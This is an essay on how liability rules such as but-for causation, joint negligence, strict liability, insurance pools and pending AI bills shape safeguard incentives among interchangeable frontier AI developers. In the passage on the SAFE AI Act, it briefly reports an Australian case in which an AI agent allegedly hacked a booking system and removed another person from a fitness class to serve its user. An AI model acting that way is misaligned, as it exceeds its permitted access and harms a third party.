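Developers choose their safeguards before a catastrophe, and courts divide the loss afterwards. A developer that expects to pay for carelessness has a reason to be careful. Two rules that seem equally fair after a catastrophe can therefore differ greatly in how well they prevent one.

### Three developers and a $900 million harm

Suppose models A, B and C are equally capable, and a catastrophe would cost its victims $900 million. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% if all three developers have good safeguards and 10% if any of them does not. The extra 9 percentage points add $81 million a year to the expected loss. Safeguards cost each developer $5 million a year, so together they could avoid that added loss for $15 million a year. Suppose also that the developers care only about what a court would make them pay, whereas in the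 earlier game each had its own reasons to fear a catastrophe.

The table shows A's expected yearly cost, including any safeguards, under three rules. Under a but-for rule, a developer pays only if the catastrophe would not have happened without its carelessness. Under negligence with joint liability, all careless developers are liable and split the damages equally. Under fixed shares, each developer pays a third whether or not it was careful, as might happen if a court divided the damages by sales.

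| Rule | A's choice | Both rivals careless | One rival careless | Both rivals careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Careful | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| But-for | Careless | $0 | $0 | $81 million |
| Negligence with joint liability | Careful | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Negligence with joint liability | Careless | $27 million | $40.5 million | $81 million |
| Fixed shares | Careful | $32 million | $32 million | $5 million |
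| Fixed shares | Careless | $27 million | $27 million | $27 million |

If nobody has safeguards, each developer expects to pay nothing under the but-for rule, so none invests. Under negligence with joint liability, A's developer can spend $5 million to avoid an expected $27 million in damages. Its rivals face the same choice, so all three invest and the risk falls to 1%. Dividing damages by actual harmful use has the same effect, because attackers would split their requests among the models without safeguards and get nothing from a model that has them.

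Under the but-for rule, if B and C have safeguards and A does not, A's developer expects to pay the full $81 million. The rule can therefore keep safeguards in place when most developers already have them, but it can't bring them back once every developer has dropped them. Fixed shares have the same weakness.

Some economists would choose the liability rule for its effects and define causation to fit. William Landes and Richard Posner argued in 1983 that conduct counts as the cause of an injury when making the defendant pay would promote an efficient amount of care. On that view, all three developers cause the catastrophe, because making them pay would avoid an $81 million loss at a cost of $15 million.

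The good result assumes that safeguards work perfectly, courts can tell who was careless, and victims always sue and win. If victims won less than about 19% of the time, a developer with two careless rivals would do better to be careless too. Ordinary negligence law also wouldn't make B's developer pay for an attack planned entirely with A, so joint liability would probably need a new statute. Dividing damages by use avoids that problem but requires good records.

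The court must also judge A by the danger of A's own model. If it instead asked what A's safeguards would have prevented when B had none, it would conclude that they were useless and that A was not careless to omit them. A court that strictly required tortious-aspect causation would also accept the diversion argument, because it would find that the missing safeguards changed nothing. In both cases, the negligence rule would reduce to the but-for rule.

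### Suppliers beyond the reach of a court

Suppose C's developer has only $20 million. It can't lose more than that, so a 9% chance of a ruinous judgment costs it an average of $1.8 million a year, and it goes without safeguards. Any developer with less than about $56 million would do the same. A's and B's developers still invest, because careful developers pay no damages. But attackers use C, so the risk stays at 10% despite the $10 million a year that A's and B's developers spend, and the victims of a $900 million catastrophe can collect at most $20 million.

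The result is much the same if C's developer is abroad and ignores American judgments. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would require foreign developers to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, developers that failed to do so could not deploy their systems in the country. This ban might work for a hosted service, but it would do little about weights that are already public.

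On the economic view of causation, the carelessness of A's developer would no longer count as a cause here, even of an attack that used A, because making that developer pay would no longer prevent anything. This is an odd result, since whether A's developer caused the harm would depend on how much money C's developer had.

Even the richest developers couldn't pay for the worst catastrophes. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion in damage, and can choose among three levels of safeguards. The last two columns of the table follow from those figures, and the final column assumes strict liability.

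| Safeguards | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Developer's own expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society does best with comprehensive safeguards, but the developer chooses the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a better incentive, because it may escape liability by taking more care. This works for the advanced safeguards, which would cost the developer $50 million in total if a court accepted them as reasonable care, compared with $60 million for the basic ones. But no rule that only makes the developer pay compensation could get it to spend $200 million on comprehensive safeguards,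 because even with no safeguards it expects to lose only $100 million. If the court required comprehensive safeguards, the developer would still choose the basic ones.

### Strict liability or negligence

According to Ramakrishnan, Gabriel Weil favors strict liability partly because he thinks negligence law examines precautions but not the decision to engage in a dangerous activity at all. Some failures come from behavior that current science can't predict or prevent, so a victim can't name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Strict liability would make the developer consider those risks too when deciding whether to release a model.

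Shavell makes a similar argument about driving. Suppose a truck driver takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. This puts more pedestrians at risk, but hardly any court would call it careless. If the driver had to pay for every accident, he would take the long route only if the view was worth the added danger.

Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. His larger objection is that nobody pays developers for many of the benefits their AI models bring. If developers had to pay for all the harm their models did, they would block useful requests, such as those for code that most people would use harmlessly. Shavell and Weil would have the government subsidize those benefits. Ramakrishnan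 doubts this would work, because even a heavily subsidized developer would gain by blocking any request that might lead to a claim.

For interchangeable models, strict liability avoids the diversion argument, but its effect on release decisions is more mixed. If no safeguards are available, strict liability based on use would cost A's developer an expected $27 million a year, even though withdrawing the model would not reduce the risk. This liability is useful if B's and C's developers face it as well and all three withdraw. But if C's developer cannot be held liable, customers lose models A and B and the public is no safer.

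### Who leaves the market first

Liability might also drive out the wrong developers. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes this risk as a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of auctions to go to whoever most overestimates the prize's value. The companies most eager to release models may be those that wrongly believe their models are the safest.

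Suppose again that no safeguards are available, and that each developer earns $20 million a year from its model. Only A's developer withdraws, because it correctly expects $27 million in liability and has the money to pay it. B's developer mistakenly expects to pay $10 million, and C's has so little money that it expects to lose only $1.8 million. Both stay in the market, attackers switch to their models, and the risk remains at 10%.

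Liability can also discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their models are. Ramakrishnan points out that a test revealing a danger can help a plaintiff prove causation, and can expose the developer to punitive damages if it released the model anyway. A company that already faces a ruinous claim may "gamble for resurrection", taking further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. These problems are worse for AI than for most products because society depends heavily on developers to discover the risks.

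### Duties that ignore the competition

For these reasons, Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, and give independent experts or officials the power to check. This approach also avoids most of the difficulties of attribution. If the law requires safeguards on every model above a certain capability level, A's developer breaks it by leaving them off, whatever its rivals do. Nobody has to prove which model an attacker used or would have used.

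Anthropic (2026) proposed rules of this kind in its *Advanced AI Framework*. They would cover developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on research. A government agency could seek fines or restrictions if a company's models, with their safeguards in place, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The agency would hold equally capable models to the same standards, and compliance would not protect a company from lawsuits. The proposal is stricter than Anthropic's own policy, which leaves room for arguments about marginal risk. But a law should make explicit that a model can "pose" a risk even when a rival's model poses the same one, which the proposal doesn't do.

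Penalties also have to exceed the cost of compliance. *A view from DC*, a column from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that state laws on frontier AI cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million. A developer that cared only about money would pay the penalty rather than spend $5 million on safeguards. An earlier version of New York's law allowed up to $10 million for a first violation, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). A federal draft from June 2026 would have allowed $1 million per violation per day. Thirty days without safeguards could then cost $30 million, so the developer would do better to comply if it thought the chance of a penalty exceeded one in six.

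Three bills or drafts before Congress in December 2026 would go further by letting the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and could limit how quickly capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, while open models have recently taken four to seven months to catch up with closed ones in cybersecurity. Lawsuits can be slower still, since years or even decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment (van der Merwe and colleagues).

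A duty that applies regardless of what competitors release has the opposite fault to the but-for rule, because it can require useless precautions. If C's weights are already public, A's and B's developers must still spend $10 million a year on safeguards that protect nobody and get in the way of legitimate users. A regulator is better placed than A's developer to decide when the duty has stopped being useful, because it can examine all three models and has no product to sell. For capabilities already in circulation, the second half of Anthropic's framework may matter more. It recommends public investment in defenses that make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out, wherever the capability comes from.

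### Pools, insurance and agreements

Compensation doesn't have to depend on attribution. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, American nuclear operators must carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, every operator pays up to a limit into a common fund, whichever reactor was responsible.

If three AI developers had a similar fund, each would pay $300 million after a $900 million catastrophe. Victims would receive the money even if investigators never learned which model the attackers had used. But because the shares are fixed, no developer would have a reason to be the first to take care.

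This problem is smaller for nuclear power because the risks from separate reactors add up. If each of three reactors added 3 percentage points of risk, an operator that made its own reactor safe would reduce its expected payments by $9 million a year, more than the $5 million cost of safeguards. An AI developer that made its own model safe would save nothing while another developer's unguarded model was available.

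The fund gives the developers a strong joint interest in safety. If all three adopt safeguards, each spends $5 million and saves $27 million. A's and B's developers would gain by paying for C's safeguards. The fund could also charge careless members more, which would give each developer its own reason to take care, much as the negligence rule does. None of this would influence a developer outside the fund.

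Compulsory insurance could give a developer a reason to take care even if it is too poor to be deterred by a lawsuit. If C's developer had to insure against its full liability under the negligence rule, a well-informed insurer would charge it at least $27 million a year without safeguards and almost nothing with them. But premiums reflect only the liability that the law creates. Under the but-for rule, with all three developers careless, the insurer would expect to pay nothing and could charge almost nothing.

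Van der Merwe and colleagues mention a proposal for compulsory insurance against catastrophic harm from releasing model weights. They warn that insurers usually want a cap on what they pay and might find such large and uncertain risks impossible to insure. Some researchers think people overestimate how well insurers monitor their customers.

Developers could instead agree among themselves to adopt the same safeguards, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors, even well-meant ones. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. A published standard for filtering dangerous requests would be easier to defend than an agreement to delay or withhold a model, but withholding matters most for open weights. A legal requirement avoids much of the problem,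 because developers are then obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other.

### How laws and bills describe causation

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to large-scale death, injury or damage. Anthropic's framework uses nearly the same definition. This wording works fairly well for overdetermined harms, because if an attacker plans the whole operation with model A, A contributes materially even if model B would have done just as well. A test of whether A materially *increased* the risk would be much weaker, since a second, equally capable model adds no risk. A developer could still argue that a replaceable contribution isn't material, but the Minnesota court that decided *Anderson* called a fire "a material element" in the damage without requiring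 it to be a but-for cause.

The definition determines what developers must assess and disclose. According to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), legislators dropped the bill's liability provisions before it passed, so the definition doesn't help victims recover their losses.

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that its sponsor has since revised, dealt with substitutes more directly. It excluded risks from information publicly available in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A developer could therefore cite a textbook but not a rival's model. This in effect set a pre-AI baseline and blocked the argument that all three developers would otherwise make. However, if somebody posted B's answers on a public website, A's developer could cite the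 website.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has drafted two liability bills for legislatures to adopt. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would make companies jointly and severally liable if their conduct was "a proximate cause" of the harm. The bill doesn't define that phrase, so courts would probably apply their state's existing rules, including the but-for test and its exceptions.

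The bill's joint liability also covers only the companies that built, modified, distributed or deployed the model that caused the harm. If an attacker used A, B's developer would owe nothing unless it had helped to make A. Developers would have to keep records for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them, but only when deciding whether the model was defective. That doesn't help a victim who can't tell whose model the attacker used.

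The institute's other bill would make developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm caused by their models. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2026), a company that releases a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version. Victims would not have to prove a defect, so they could avoid the diversion argument. They would still have to prove which model the attacker used, which is hardest for open weights.

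One federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian case that this rule would suit. A user asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Harms like this are rarely overdetermined, because another agent would probably not have done the same thing. The rule appears to fit deliberate misuse less well, since the attacker intends the harm.

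Under the AI LEAD Act's rule on defective design, as given on Congress.wiki, a victim must usually show that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced the foreseeable risks "posed by the covered product". This wording favors the victim, because a filter on A would reduce the risks posed by A even if attackers then moved to B. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would also sometimes let a court infer that a design defect caused the harm. The Institute for Law & AI recommends that Congress establish joint and several liability for harms involving AI. The incentives would depend greatly on whether that liability reached rival suppliers or only companies that had worked on the same model.

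Ramakrishnan suggests another rule: if a developer caused a catastrophe and had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used, it would face extra damages, and its directors could be personally liable. One careful company could then raise the standard for its competitors. But he would apply the rule only if the missing precaution was plausibly a but-for cause of the harm. If A's developer adopted a filter and B's and C's did not, B's and C's developers could each escape the rule by arguing that the attacker would have got the same help from the other's model. A legislature could close that gap by asking whether the filter would have stopped the attacker from getting the help from the model actually used.
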